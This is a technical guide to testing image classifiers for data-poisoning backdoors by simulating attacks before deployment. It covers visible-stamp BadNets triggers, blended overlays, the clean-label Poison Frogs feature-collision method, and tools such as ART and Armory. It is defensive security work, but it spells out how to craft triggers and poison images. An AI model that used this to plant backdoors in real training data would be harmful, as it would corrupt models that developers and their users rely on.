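# Testing image classifiers for vulnerability to data-poisoning watermarks by simulating attacks before deployment

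## What a poisoning watermark is and how a simulated attack tests for it

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits or a few dozen types of road sign. Developers collect labeled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers agree with the labels. In data poisoning, an attacker adds, alters or relabels training images so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. Many such attacks add a watermark to the images, which can be either a visible stamp or a faint overlay of another picture. Before releasing a model, a developer can simulate the attack by poisoning a copy of the training data, training a model on it, and measuring how that model responds to an attacker's input.

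### How a classifier comes to rely on a mark

To a computer a picture is a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each dot or three if the picture is in color. A neural network, the usual kind of classifier, passes those numbers through layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is its answer. Adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them, govern the arithmetic. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced the visible-stamp attack, write training as a search for the weights that make the total error smallest:

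Θ* = arg min over Θ of Σ L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i)

Here x_i is a training picture, z_i is its label, and F_Θ(x_i) is the network's output when its weights are Θ. The loss function L measures how far the output is from the label. Training goes through the pictures many times and adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch to lower the loss. The developer then scores the network on pictures left out of training.

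Any feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss, whether it is the outline of an ear or a white square in the corner, because the loss formula has no term for what a picture shows. Suppose 500 pictures in a training set have the same white square and are all labeled "cat". Real cats differ in pose, color and lighting, while the square is always the same pixels in the same place. A modest change in the weights links the square to "cat" and reduces the loss on all 500 pictures at once.

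The cue can be invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, so that each class tended to have its own JPEG compression setting. The more strongly the setting correlated with the class, the more the trained networks relied on traces of compression. At the stronger settings, the networks also did worse on the original test photographs.

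How quickly the loss falls during training shows how easy a planted mark is to learn. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with each of nine attacks in turn. In all nine cases the loss fell much faster on the poisoned pictures than on the clean ones, and in six it was close to zero after two passes through the data. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a broad comparison of attacks and defenses, reports the same pattern in most cases, with some exceptions. With the stamp attack from *BadNets*, the network sometimes learned the marked pictures more slowly than the clean ones but still learned the mark well in the end. A developer who watches for an early drop in the loss could therefore miss a successful attack.

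A model trained on poisoned images does not always learn the mark. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) finds that the outcome depends on the share of poisoned images, the size of the mark, and the complexity of the model. It also finds that regularization (a penalty on complexity during training) can produce models that classify clean images accurately but are too simple to learn the mark as well. The same poisoned images can therefore succeed against one training process and fail against another, which is the reason to test one's own.

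### Three things called a watermark

The simplest kind of poisoning watermark is a visible stamp. An attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and gives them all the same false label. After training, the pattern acts as a trigger, making the model give the attacker's chosen answer when it appears in an image at test time. The learned link between trigger and answer is called a backdoor. This is a changed-label attack (often called "dirty-label" in the literature) because the marked images get false labels. The attacker wants the model to mistake images of one class, the source class, for another, the target class.

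To spread a faint overlay across a whole picture, the attacker blends an image t into a training image b at an opacity γ, so that each pixel of the result is γ·t + (1 − γ)·b. At γ = 0.2, the result is 80% original and 20% overlay. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used blended patterns as triggers, with false labels, so the attacker had to present the pattern again at test time. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, call that a watermark too, but their own overlay is the target image, a test image they want the model to misclassify. They blend it at 20 to 30% opacity into training images from the class they want the model to assign to it. They combine this with feature collision, an adjustment that brings images close together in the network's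 internal representation. The attack is called clean-label because the training images keep labels that look correct to a person. It needs no trigger, since the target image itself stays unaltered.

Clean-label backdoor attacks, which leave the labels unchanged, typically need more poisoned images than attacks that change them, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks. The number can still be very small. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a clean-label trigger that succeeded on up to 95.72% of attempts after its designers poisoned 20 CIFAR-10 images, or 0.04% of the training set.

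The third kind of watermark is the ownership watermark, which owners of image collections add to trace who has trained on their data. In the scheme that *X-Mark* (2026) describes for medical images, the owner marks part of a data set before releasing it, queries a suspicious model with marked images, and uses a statistical test to see whether the model misclassifies them in the expected way. This is technically a backdoor, and *HoneyImage* (2025) objects that such schemes can also hurt legitimate users of the data because they work by making a model misclassify. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, warn of misunderstandings when an authorized user unknowingly trains on such images, and propose that owners give approved users a key for detecting the poisoning. An unexplained mark in bought or borrowed images is therefore not proof of an attack. Only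 the stamp and the overlay matter for what follows.

### Testing a pipeline and inspecting a model

A simulated attack tests whether a training pipeline (the data sources, network design and training settings) would learn a planted mark if an attacker supplied one. The developer adds a mark to the training data and retrains. Retraining on poisoned data cannot show whether a finished model, perhaps one from an outside supplier, already contains a backdoor. To find that out, the developer has to inspect the model, for example by trigger inversion, a search for the smallest mark that would flip its answers. Vassilev and colleagues list model inspection before deployment as a separate class of defense.

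Neither answer can replace the other, because a pipeline that readily learns any stamp still produces a sound model if nobody poisons the data, and a model that passes inspection today offers no assurance about next month's model, trained on new images. Attackers can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the data. In Gu and colleagues' main scenario, the attacker is a contractor who trains the network for a client and may set the weights by hand. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), treats tampering with a model's weights as a separate point of entry from poisoning its training set. This matters for transfer learning, the common practice of reusing a network trained on other data and retraining all or part of it for a new task. A simulated poisoning of the new task's images can show whether the retraining step would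 learn a mark, but not whether the borrowed network already had a backdoor.

### The simulation step by step

The tester first writes down whether the attacker can alter existing images or only add new ones, whether he controls the labels, how much he knows about the network, and whether he can present a marked image to the system once it is in use. These assumptions determine which attack to simulate. Someone who leaves pictures on the web for an automated collector cannot control the labels and needs a clean-label method, while a dishonest member of the labeling team can change the labels. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data, and suggested an insider on the data-collection team as a realistic case.

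The same statement sets the poisoning budget, which is the number of training images the attacker may alter. It should give the budget both as a number and as a share of a stated total, because either figure can mislead alone. For example, 5% is 400 images in a set of 8,000 but 30,000 images in a set of 600,000. Chen and colleagues planted a trigger in a face-recognition model with around 50 images in a training set of about 600,000, less than 0.01%. A developer with a data set of that size who simulates only a 5% attack has tested a much larger attack than a real attacker would need.

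Next the developer trains a control model on the unpoisoned data, with the same network design and settings that the poisoned model will have. Even a clean model can assign marked images to the target class, because the stamp may cover the part of a picture that distinguishes the two classes, and some source-class images look like the target class anyway. The developer needs the control model to measure how many marked images would end up in the target class without poisoning.

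The tester poisons an isolated copy of the data, in storage that the real training jobs do not read. A script picks images at random up to the budget, applies the mark, changes the labels if the scenario permits it, and records which files it changed. Software packages such as ART and Armory automate much of this. The copy has to contain the whole training set, including the clean images. Training on the poisoned images and little else would save time, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that the results can be badly misleading.

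Clarke and colleagues worked with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a small network already trained to recognize all ten. They stamped a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labeled them all 7, and trained the network further on these together with correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Then they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it in training. The network classified 9.8% of them as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 to the same 500 poisoned ones, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead gave only 6.2%, so the amount of data was not the cause. Their explanation is that in the first mixture every 0 to 4 had both the patch and the label 7, so the network could learn to associate the label with the digit's shape. Once the training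 data included unpatched digits with correct labels, only the patch predicted a 7. The network almost always classified patched test images of 0 to 4 as 7 in either case, so a developer who tested only those digits would have seen no difference. The experiment was small and the task easy, but repeating the full mixture in a simulated attack requires little beyond computing time.

Retraining then follows the real procedure exactly, including data augmentation, the random cropping, flipping and similar changes that many developers apply to images during training. Li and colleagues switched augmentation off for their experiments because it hinders backdoors. That is reasonable in a study of how networks learn triggers, but a developer who normally uses augmentation would be testing a different pipeline by switching it off. The starting weights and the order of the images are also random, so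 a single run is weak evidence. Clarke and colleagues averaged 20 runs in their digit experiment.

The developer then tests both models on two sets of images, one unaltered and one with the mark added to pictures that neither model has trained on. In an attack on a single target image, the attacker adds nothing at test time, so the developer instead checks how each model classifies that image. The developer repeats the whole process with many target images because one trial yields only a success or a failure.

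After the comparison, the developer quarantines or deletes the poisoned data and the poisoned model. Clean-label images in particular look ordinary enough that someone could add them to a later training set by mistake, and anyone who knows the trigger can use the model's backdoor. The developer can recreate both the data and the model from the script, its log and the random seeds.

### The measures and a worked example

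Three measures carry most of the weight. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacked test images that the model assigns to the target class. The third is the change in clean accuracy between the control model and the poisoned one, which indicates how well the attack would hide. In the notation of Abbasi and colleagues, with f for the model, T for the operation that adds the mark and y_tgt for the target class, the attack success rate is

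ASR = Pr[f(T(x)) = y_tgt]

where x is a random test image. Taken literally, this counts images that belong to the target class already. With ten classes of equal size, a perfect model that ignored the mark altogether would score 10%. The usual remedy is to leave the target class out of the attacked test set, or, when the attacker cares about one source class, to use images from that class alone.

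In an invented example, a developer has a classifier for ten species of mushroom and fears that someone could make a poisonous species (the source class) pass for an edible one (the target class). She stamps a small yellow square on 500 of her 50,000 training images, a budget of 1%, relabels them as the edible species, and retrains the classifier. Her test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of each species.

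| Invented results | Control model | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, 10,000 unmarked images | 94.1% | 93.9% | −0.2 points |
| Unmarked source-class images assigned to the target class | 15 of 1,000 | 16 of 1,000 | +0.1 points |
| Marked source-class images assigned to the target class | 20 of 1,000 | 870 of 1,000 | +85 points |

The attack success rate is 87%. The control model, trained without the square, classifies 2% of the same marked images as edible, so poisoning accounts for 85 points. The middle row shows that the poisoned model distinguishes the two species as well as the control does when the square is absent, so a general tendency to confuse them doesn't explain the difference. If the control model had misclassified 600 of the marked images, that would mean the square was hiding whatever distinguishes the species, and poisoning would account for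 only 27 points.

With 1,000 test images, the 87% figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. That margin reflects only the choice of test images. Training again on the same poisoned data might give a noticeably different figure, which is another reason to repeat the run.

### Why an ordinary test set misses the backdoor

Most developers look at the first row of such a table, where the two models differ by only 20 images in 10,000. A change of random seed could produce a difference that large. An ordinary test set contains no marked images, so nothing in it activates the backdoor. Gu and colleagues assume that the user accepts a network if its accuracy on held-out images reaches some threshold, so the attacker's first requirement is that the backdoored network reach it.

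Khan and Abusaqer (2026) ran a small simulated attack of this kind in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They took 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, and trained three simple classifiers on each dataset. They then stamped a white three-by-three-pixel square on 5, 10 or 20% of the training images, relabeled those images as class 0, and retrained the classifiers. The attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100% in all 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and poisoning rate. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.15 percentage points on MNIST and 3.3 on Fashion-MNIST. One classifier, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), had the same accuracy on Fashion-MNIST before and after 5% poisoning, 84.55%, but the poisoned version assigned 99.2% of stamped images to class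 0. These success rates don't predict results for photographs, because the test used tiny grayscale images with the stamp always in the same corner, and even the lowest poisoning rate was high. Khan and Abusaqer also don't report how often their clean models assigned stamped images to class 0, so it is unclear how much of each success rate is due to poisoning.

Poisoning meant to degrade a model's overall performance is easier to notice than a watermark. Vassilev and colleagues observe that it usually shows up in standard performance figures. When Khan and Abusaqer gave 20% of the MNIST training images random wrong labels and no stamp, the accuracy of their logistic regression classifier dropped by 7 points. Their random forest lost less than 1 point, so steady accuracy is weak evidence that even this kind of poisoning is absent.

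A backdoor can raise a classifier's accuracy on a held-out test set if that set comes from the same poisoned collection as the training images. Developers often gather all their pictures before splitting them, so some of the stamped images with false labels end up in the test set. The backdoored model gives the false label for these images, and the scoring script counts it as correct. Stojnić and colleagues measured a similar effect with compression settings. As they strengthened a class-by-class compression pattern in the training photographs, accuracy rose on test photographs recompressed in the same pattern and fell on the original test photographs.

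## Visible stamps with changed labels: the BadNets attack and its simulation in ART and Armory

The stamp attack that Gu and colleagues introduced in *BadNets* is still the basic poisoning test in current software packages. Several seemingly minor details of the original experiments would change the results of a developer's own test.

### Stamped digits

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST and a small convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across the picture. After training on clean digits, the network classified 99.5% of test digits correctly. They tried two marks in the bottom right corner, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. They first checked that this corner is dark in every unmarked digit, so that no clean image could set off the attack by accident.

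BadNets poisoned the data by adding stamped copies of randomly chosen training images, with false labels, to the training set. The originals stayed in with their correct labels, so the set still contained unstamped examples of every digit. Clarke and colleagues later found that such examples strongly affect whether a network learns the mark or the shape.

In the first version of the attack, the attacker labeled stamped images of one digit as one other digit. The researchers tested all 90 pairs of digits with the single-pixel mark. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of stamped digits did not get the attacker's label. In the second version, the attacker labeled every stamped digit as the next digit up, so a stamped 3 became a 4. This requires the network to both recognize the digit and detect the mark. The network gave the attacker's label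 to more than 99% of stamped images, and its average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the clean network.

The digit attack still worked when stamped images made up only 10% of the training data. That is about 6,000 of the 60,000 images in the standard MNIST training set, a large number for an outsider to slip in. In some runs the researchers also had to change the training settings (the size of each weight adjustment and the number of images per batch) before training would converge. The contractor in their scenario can do this because he controls the whole training process, but someone who can only contribute images can't. A developer who keeps her normal settings may therefore see a lower success rate than the paper reports, and her result is the relevant one for an attacker who can only contribute images.

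### Stickers on traffic signs

The second set of experiments used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs and a network that locates a sign and then classifies it as a stop, speed-limit or warning sign. The marks were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. Gu and colleagues digitally pasted them onto stop signs and relabeled those signs as speed-limit signs. They do not say how many images they poisoned.

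| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stamped stop signs classified as speed-limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The researchers conclude that such networks would pass a user's validation test. The overall averages support this conclusion, but accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by 3.6 to 12 points. Some of that drop may be chance, because the researchers trained only one network per sticker. Still, a developer is more likely to notice this attack by comparing each class's accuracy with a control model's than by looking only at the average.

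Another variant gave stamped signs a random wrong label. The poisoned network classified only 1.3% of stamped signs correctly. The clean network classified 82.0% of the same stamped signs correctly, compared with 90.0% without the sticker, so the yellow square alone lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points. The stop-sign results lack this comparison. The poisoned network also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

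The last experiment tested transfer learning. Gu and colleagues retrained the poisoned US network on clean photographs of Swedish signs, updating only the final three layers and keeping the convolutional layers fixed, a common shortcut. The new network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network built from a clean US model. On signs with the sticker, it was 61.6% accurate, compared with 70.2% for the network built from the clean model. The backdoor had survived in a weakened form, as a general loss of accuracy of about 9 points on signs with the sticker.

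The backdoor survived because some neurons in the last convolutional layer responded only to the sticker, and retraining did not change that layer. When the researchers multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20, accuracy on stamped Swedish signs dropped to 45.1%, while accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3%. This step requires access to the model, so a developer who simulates the attack only by poisoning images will not reproduce it.

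### Running the test with ART

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is an open-source Python library, originally from IBM Research, for attacking and defending machine-learning models. It implements the BadNets attack in the class PoisoningAttackBackdoor. According to ART's *art.attacks.poisoning* documentation, the developer creates the attack by supplying a function, or a list of functions, that takes images and returns them with the mark added. She then passes in the images to poison and the target label, and gets back the marked images and their new labels.

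The class does nothing more. In the mushroom example, the developer would write a function that draws the yellow square, then pass her 500 chosen images to the class with the edible species as the target label. Her own code has to add the results to the training copy, retrain the model and score it. She also has to decide whether to replace the original images with the stamped ones or keep both. Gu and colleagues added stamped copies, so the source class kept all its original images.

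A developer who writes her own marking function can test marks that might turn up in her data, such as a supplier's logo, but she can easily get the pixel scale wrong. Many pipelines rescale pixel values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1 before training. If the function writes 255 for "white" into rescaled images, it produces a square 255 times brighter than the brightest valid pixel, and the network will learn it far too easily. The best safeguard is to look at several marked images in the form the network receives.

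ART also covers other poisoning attacks, including the faint overlay, whose opacity setting it calls "watermark". Its settings for how much data to poison need care. For the clean-label backdoor attack, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation describes the setting as a percentage of the data, with a default of 0.33, but adds that the attack poisons only images in the target class.

The library is usable but has not been updated recently. Cankurt, in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, a product review from March 2026, gives the current version as 1.20.1, released in July 2025, and describes the library as an actively developed project of the Linux Foundation's AI and data arm. However, OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* page lists the last code update as 180 days old on June 9, 2026. Versions up to 1.20.1 also have a security flaw. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* entry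 describes a component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs, that loads model files unsafely, so a malicious file can run code on the tester's machine. A developer who stamps her own images on her own computer does not need that component. Anyone using ART to evaluate models from outside sources should avoid the component or isolate the job.

SecML-Torch is an alternative library for PyTorch, a widely used framework for training networks. Its *Poisoning Attacks* tutorial runs the BadNets test in a few dozen lines, using a class that also selects the images and inserts them. The tutorial puts a white four-by-four-pixel square on some of 10,000 MNIST digits, labels the stamped ones 1, and trains a network for one pass through the data. Clean accuracy is 63.3% and the attack success rate is 43%. Both are far below what Gu and colleagues achieved on the same kind of data,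 probably because the training is so short.

The tutorial is a good introduction to the code, but its measurements are not a good model for developers to copy. The text gives a poisoning rate of 10%, while the code sets 20%. The success rate includes test digits that really are 1s, about 126 of the 1,000. If the network classified all of those as 1, it misclassified only about 35% of the others. The tutorial later introduces a comparison model named "normal", but the code trains it on the same stamped data, so there is no control model. This second model's clean accuracy is 72.4%, 9 points higher than the first's after training on identical images, which shows how much a single short run can vary.

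### What Armory measures

ART supplies the attacks, but users have to set up the rest of the experiment. Two Six Technologies developed Armory to try to standardize the whole procedure. It did so for GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a program of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, the program's goals were defenses that work against broad categories of attack and a testbed that measures them in realistic scenarios. DARPA (2021) notes that ART began outside the program and that Armory relies heavily on it for attacks. The user writes a configuration file that names the data, model, attack and defense, and Armory runs the experiment from start to finish.

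Armory's *Poisoning* page, which dates from October 2022, defines four measures for backdoor attacks. All four describe a model trained on poisoned data:

- clean accuracy on all classes
- clean accuracy on the source class alone
- accuracy on the whole test set after Armory has stamped the source-class images
- attack success rate, measured on stamped source-class images only

A successful, well-hidden attack should score high on all four. The second measure, like the middle row of the mushroom table, is meant to rule out ordinary confusion between the two classes.

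The third measure depends heavily on the number of classes. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on each of ten classes with 1,000 test images apiece, and the stamp sends 95% of source-class images to the target class. The other nine classes contribute 8,100 correct answers and the source class at most 50, so accuracy on the whole set is at most 81.5%. With only two classes, the same attack would leave accuracy at 47.5% or less. For a two-class model, such as one that sorts products into sound and defective, a low score on this measure is therefore not a sign that the attack failed.

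These measures do not include a control model, which the user can get by running the same configuration with dataset poisoning switched off. Setting the poisoned fraction to zero instead sometimes makes ART stop with an error, according to Armory documentation. The control run should still stamp the test images, because the user needs to subtract its success rate on those images from the poisoned model's.

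Armory also includes Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack on individual test images. This attack has its own set of measures because it doesn't add a stamp at test time.

### The perfect filter and the fairness checks

Armory's main purpose was to compare defenses, many of which are filters that try to find and remove poisoned images before training. Its *Scenarios* page lists two artificial baselines alongside the real defenses. The random filter discards images regardless of whether they are poisoned. The perfect filter removes exactly the poisoned images, which is possible only because the test software has a record of which ones they are.

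The perfect filter shows how much filtering could help. In the mushroom example, the attack success rate was 87% with poisoning and 2% in the control model. If training after perfect filtering also gives 2%, and training after a real filter gives 40%, the real filter has reduced the rate by 47 of a possible 85 percentage points. Clean accuracy can be compared in the same way. If the model is several points less accurate after real filtering than after perfect filtering, the likely reason is that the real filter removed good images and missed poisoned ones.

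A filter may also discard good images unevenly. Armory checks for this by using a separate, already trained network to divide each class into typical images and outliers. It then compares how often the filter removed images from each group. For a class C split into groups C₁ and C₂, where f counts the images removed, the measure is

Filter bias = f(C₁)/|C₁| − f(C₂)/|C₂|

A filter bias of zero means that the filter removed the same share of both groups. Suppose a class has 4,000 typical clean images and 1,000 unusual ones, and the filter discards 80 of the first and 150 of the second. The shares are 2% and 15%, so the filter bias is −0.13. The filter removed only 4.6% of the class overall, but it removed 15% of the unusual images, which were probably already the hardest for the model to classify. Armory also calculates model bias in the same way, using the share of each group that the trained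 model classifies correctly.

In *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* (2022), Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues, including several Armory developers, found that many of the defenses they tested improved robustness but reduced fairness between subgroups.

Another check compares the class proportions of the clean images that a filter wrongly removed with those of the clean data as a whole. Armory documentation calls the result perplexity and describes it as a number between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning identical proportions. However, the formula printed there is e^KL, where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. KL is never negative, so e^KL is never below 1. If there are ten equal classes and all the wrongly removed images belong to one of them, the printed formula gives 10, while its reciprocal gives 0.1, which is within the documented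 range. Anyone who reports this number should check which version the code calculates.

### Whether Armory is still maintained

The original Armory is no longer in development. Its last release, 0.19.2, fixed an error in the poisoning scenarios and was more than two years old in mid-2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*. The original is only for participants in the GARD program, and everyone else should use its successor, armory-library, according to the project's notice on Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* page.

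The successor grew out of work for JATIC, a Defense Department project on AI testing. Its version numbers give the year and month of release, according to Two Six Technologies' *open source strategy*, so version 24.6.1, listed on DepScope's *armory-library* page, would date from June 2024. Ecosyste.ms records a change to the code in July 2025. The sample notebook recommended on Two Six Technologies' *armory-library* page tests a food classifier against altered test images, without any poisoning. A developer who wants the poisoning scenarios should therefore check that the newer library has them before building on it.

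The old code is still useful as a design example. A file listing on uithub, a site that mirrors code repositories, shows trigger images called "watermarking" and "copyright" and CIFAR-10 configurations for both. Each trigger has one configuration with no defense, one with the perfect filter, one with the random filter, and two with real defenses. A developer can build the same set of comparisons around ART without running Armory.

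### When 10% means 1%

Armory's fraction_poisoned setting controls the amount of poison, but its meaning varies between tests. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. In the changed-label test, the setting is a fraction of the source class, so 0.1 means 500 images, or 1% of the training data. In the Witches' Brew test, it is a fraction of the whole training set, so 0.1 means 5,000 images, or 10% of the data. Anyone comparing the two tests' success rates at 0.1 would be giving the Witches' Brew attacker ten times as many images.

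Armory also caps the number of images that Witches' Brew can poison. The attack alters only images of the target class, and with a single target class there are exactly 5,000 of those, so a setting of 0.1 already poisons the entire class. Raising the setting to 0.3 changes nothing, and a graph of attack success against the poisoned fraction would level off at 10% for a reason unrelated to the model. To compare the two attacks at 500 images each, the user has to set 0.1 for the changed-label test and 0.01 for Witches' Brew.

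When classes differ in size, the same fraction also produces different numbers of poisoned images. At a fraction of 0.1, a source class with 2,000 training images of one type of traffic sign yields 200 poisoned images, while a class with 200 yields 20. Even a correctly stated share of the whole data set is a poor basis for comparing experiments, because, as *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) found, an attack's success at a fixed percentage can depend strongly on the size of the data set.

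### How much the mark and the network matter

In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), Truong, Jones and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Western Washington University varied the conditions of the BadNets test one by one. They used CIFAR-10 and Flowers, a set of 4,242 larger photographs of five kinds of flower. They tested ResNet-50, NasNet and the smaller NasNet-Mobile, all pretrained on ImageNet.

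In their scenario, a developer trains a classifier on a public data set that someone has poisoned, then retrains it on a smaller, trusted set of her own. They put 76% of the images in the public set and 19% in the trusted one, and kept 5% for measuring the attack. Their 10% poisoning rate is a percentage of the target class, which differs from both of Armory's definitions. It amounts to 1% of the training images on CIFAR-10 and between 1.7% and 2.5% on Flowers, depending on the target class.

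Two of the four triggers were black squares, one always in the same place and one in a random position. The other two covered the whole picture: vertical stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave, at 10% opacity, and a "low-variance" pattern built from directions in which the training images hardly differ, at 50% opacity. With all four triggers, the marked images got the target class's label. In the table, the number before the arrow is the attack success rate after training on the poisoned set, and the number after the arrow is the rate once the network had also trained on the trusted images.

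| Data and trigger | ResNet-50 | NasNet | NasNet-Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, fixed square | 75% → 8% | 65% → 18% | 33% → 5% |
| Flowers, random square | 64% → 9% | 58% → 14% | 15% → 5% |
| Flowers, stripes | 24% → 6% | 18% → 6% | 14% → 6% |
| Flowers, low-variance | 26% → 5% | 6% → 4% | 12% → 6% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed square | 74% → 4% | 74% → 9% | 67% → 5% |
| CIFAR-10, random square | 61% → 4% | 53% → 8% | 43% → 3% |
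| CIFAR-10, stripes | 90% → 6% | 63% → 8% | 79% → 8% |
| CIFAR-10, low-variance | 55% → 5% | 6% → 2% | 16% → 5% |

No trigger was the strongest across all datasets and networks. The stripes beat the fixed square on CIFAR-10 with two of the three networks, but were much weaker on Flowers. NasNet-Mobile looked fairly resistant on Flowers but much less so on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy hardly changed between triggers, so it did not show which attacks had worked.

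The choice of source images also made a large difference. When Truong and colleagues drew the same number of stamped images from all the other classes instead of from one, the success rate of the stripes on CIFAR-10 rose from 58% to 97% with ResNet-50 and from 27% to 73% with NasNet. They suggest that a network learns the mark better when it appears on many kinds of object with the same label. Armory's standard scenario takes all its stamped images from one source class, so its results may understate the success of an attacker who can use all the other classes.

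Retraining on trusted images removed most of the backdoor in every case, and what remained was sometimes no more than ordinary error. ResNet-50 misclassified about 26% of clean CIFAR-10 images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 3% of images would land in any given class without an attack, which is close to the 4% success rate that remained for the square. Ordinary error doesn't explain the 18% that remained for NasNet on Flowers, because the network misclassified only about 12% of clean flowers.

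This result looks more encouraging than the one for Swedish signs, where the backdoor survived retraining. A likely reason is that Gu and colleagues had frozen the layers containing the neurons that responded to the sticker. The trusted images in the later study also came from the same collection as the poisoned ones, and there were a quarter as many, which is more than many developers have. Retraining was also less reliable against whole-picture patterns at higher opacity. A developer who relies on retraining as a safeguard should test it with her own trusted data and with the same layers frozen as in production.

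Truong and colleagues also tested regularization, using the fixed square on Flowers and training 50 ResNet-50 models for each method. Without regularization, the attack success rate averaged 82%. The most effective method, soft nearest neighbors loss, adds a penalty based on the distances between images in the network's internal representation. It reduced the average to 51% and slightly lowered clean accuracy, but the results varied more from run to run. Two other methods helped less, and a fourth, Manifold Mixup, did not help. Because the attack still succeeded about half the time with the best method, regularization of this kind is at best a partial defense.

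### Reading a pass or a fail

Most ordinary pipelines will learn a visible stamp if the attacker can relabel enough images, so an attack that uses many stamped images should succeed, and its success confirms that the test is working. It is more useful to find the smallest number of images at which the attack succeeds. The developer can do this by repeating the test with, say, 10, 50, 250 and 500 stamped images, using several random seeds for each.

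She can then compare that number with how many images one supplier or one member of the labeling team could change. Suppose 50 stamped images are enough in a training set of 50,000. A random sample of 1,000 images, checked by eye, will contain one stamped image on average and none more than a third of the time. Spot checks are then too weak, and limiting how many labels one person can change without review would help more.

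A pass deserves more suspicion than a failure, so the developer should first check whether the model gives the false label to the stamped images it trained on. If it doesn't, the training may have been too short, as in the SecML-Torch tutorial, or a processing step may have destroyed the mark, as random cropping can when the stamp is in a corner. If production training crops images in the same way, it offers the same protection, but an attacker could move the stamp to the middle.

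A pass, if it holds up, applies only to the mark and poisoning budget tested. On CIFAR-10, NasNet assigned 6% of images with the low-variance pattern to the target class, but 63% of images with the stripes. A developer who had tried only the low-variance pattern would have judged the network safe. A pass also doesn't cover clean-label attacks.

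## Faint overlays with correct labels: the Poison Frogs attack

A developer who checks every training label would catch the stamped stop signs from *BadNets*, which are visibly mislabeled as speed-limit signs. In the clean-label attack that Shafahi and colleagues published in 2018, the poisoned images have correct labels, so this check would not reveal them. The attacker also never alters the target image he wants the model to misclassify. One of the paper's examples is face recognition at a staffed security desk, where an attacker cannot tamper with the input.

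The attacker needs to know the network and its weights, but not the training data. Shafahi and colleagues consider this realistic because many developers build on the same few published networks.

### What the attack minimizes

The last layer of a classifier does not work on pixels. It receives a list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers have computed from the picture, and it separates the classes by drawing boundaries between these lists. Two pictures that look different to a person can have nearly identical features. Feature collision exploits this. The attacker takes an ordinary image b from the target class and searches for a similar-looking image p whose features match those of the target image t:

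p = arg min over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features for image x. The first term is the squared distance between the features of x and those of the target image, so minimizing it moves the poison image next to the target image as the last layer sees them. The second term is the squared distance in pixels from the ordinary image, and it keeps the result looking like b, so that a person would still give it b's label. The weight β sets the balance between the two. (Shafahi and colleagues call the target class the "base class".)

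The search alternates between two steps. The first changes the pixels slightly to bring the image's features closer to those of the target image. The second averages the result with b, which undoes part of the visible change.

Suppose the target image shows a fish and b shows a dog. The finished poison image looks like a dog and has the label "dog", but its features place it among the fish. A network trained on it has to shift its decision boundary to classify this image as a dog. The target fish has almost the same features, so it ends up on the dog side too.

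### One poison image and a frozen network

Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on transfer learning. They took InceptionV3, a large network already trained on ImageNet, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer to distinguish dogs from fish using 900 pictures of each. They did this 1,099 times, each time with a different test picture as the target and a single poison image made for it.

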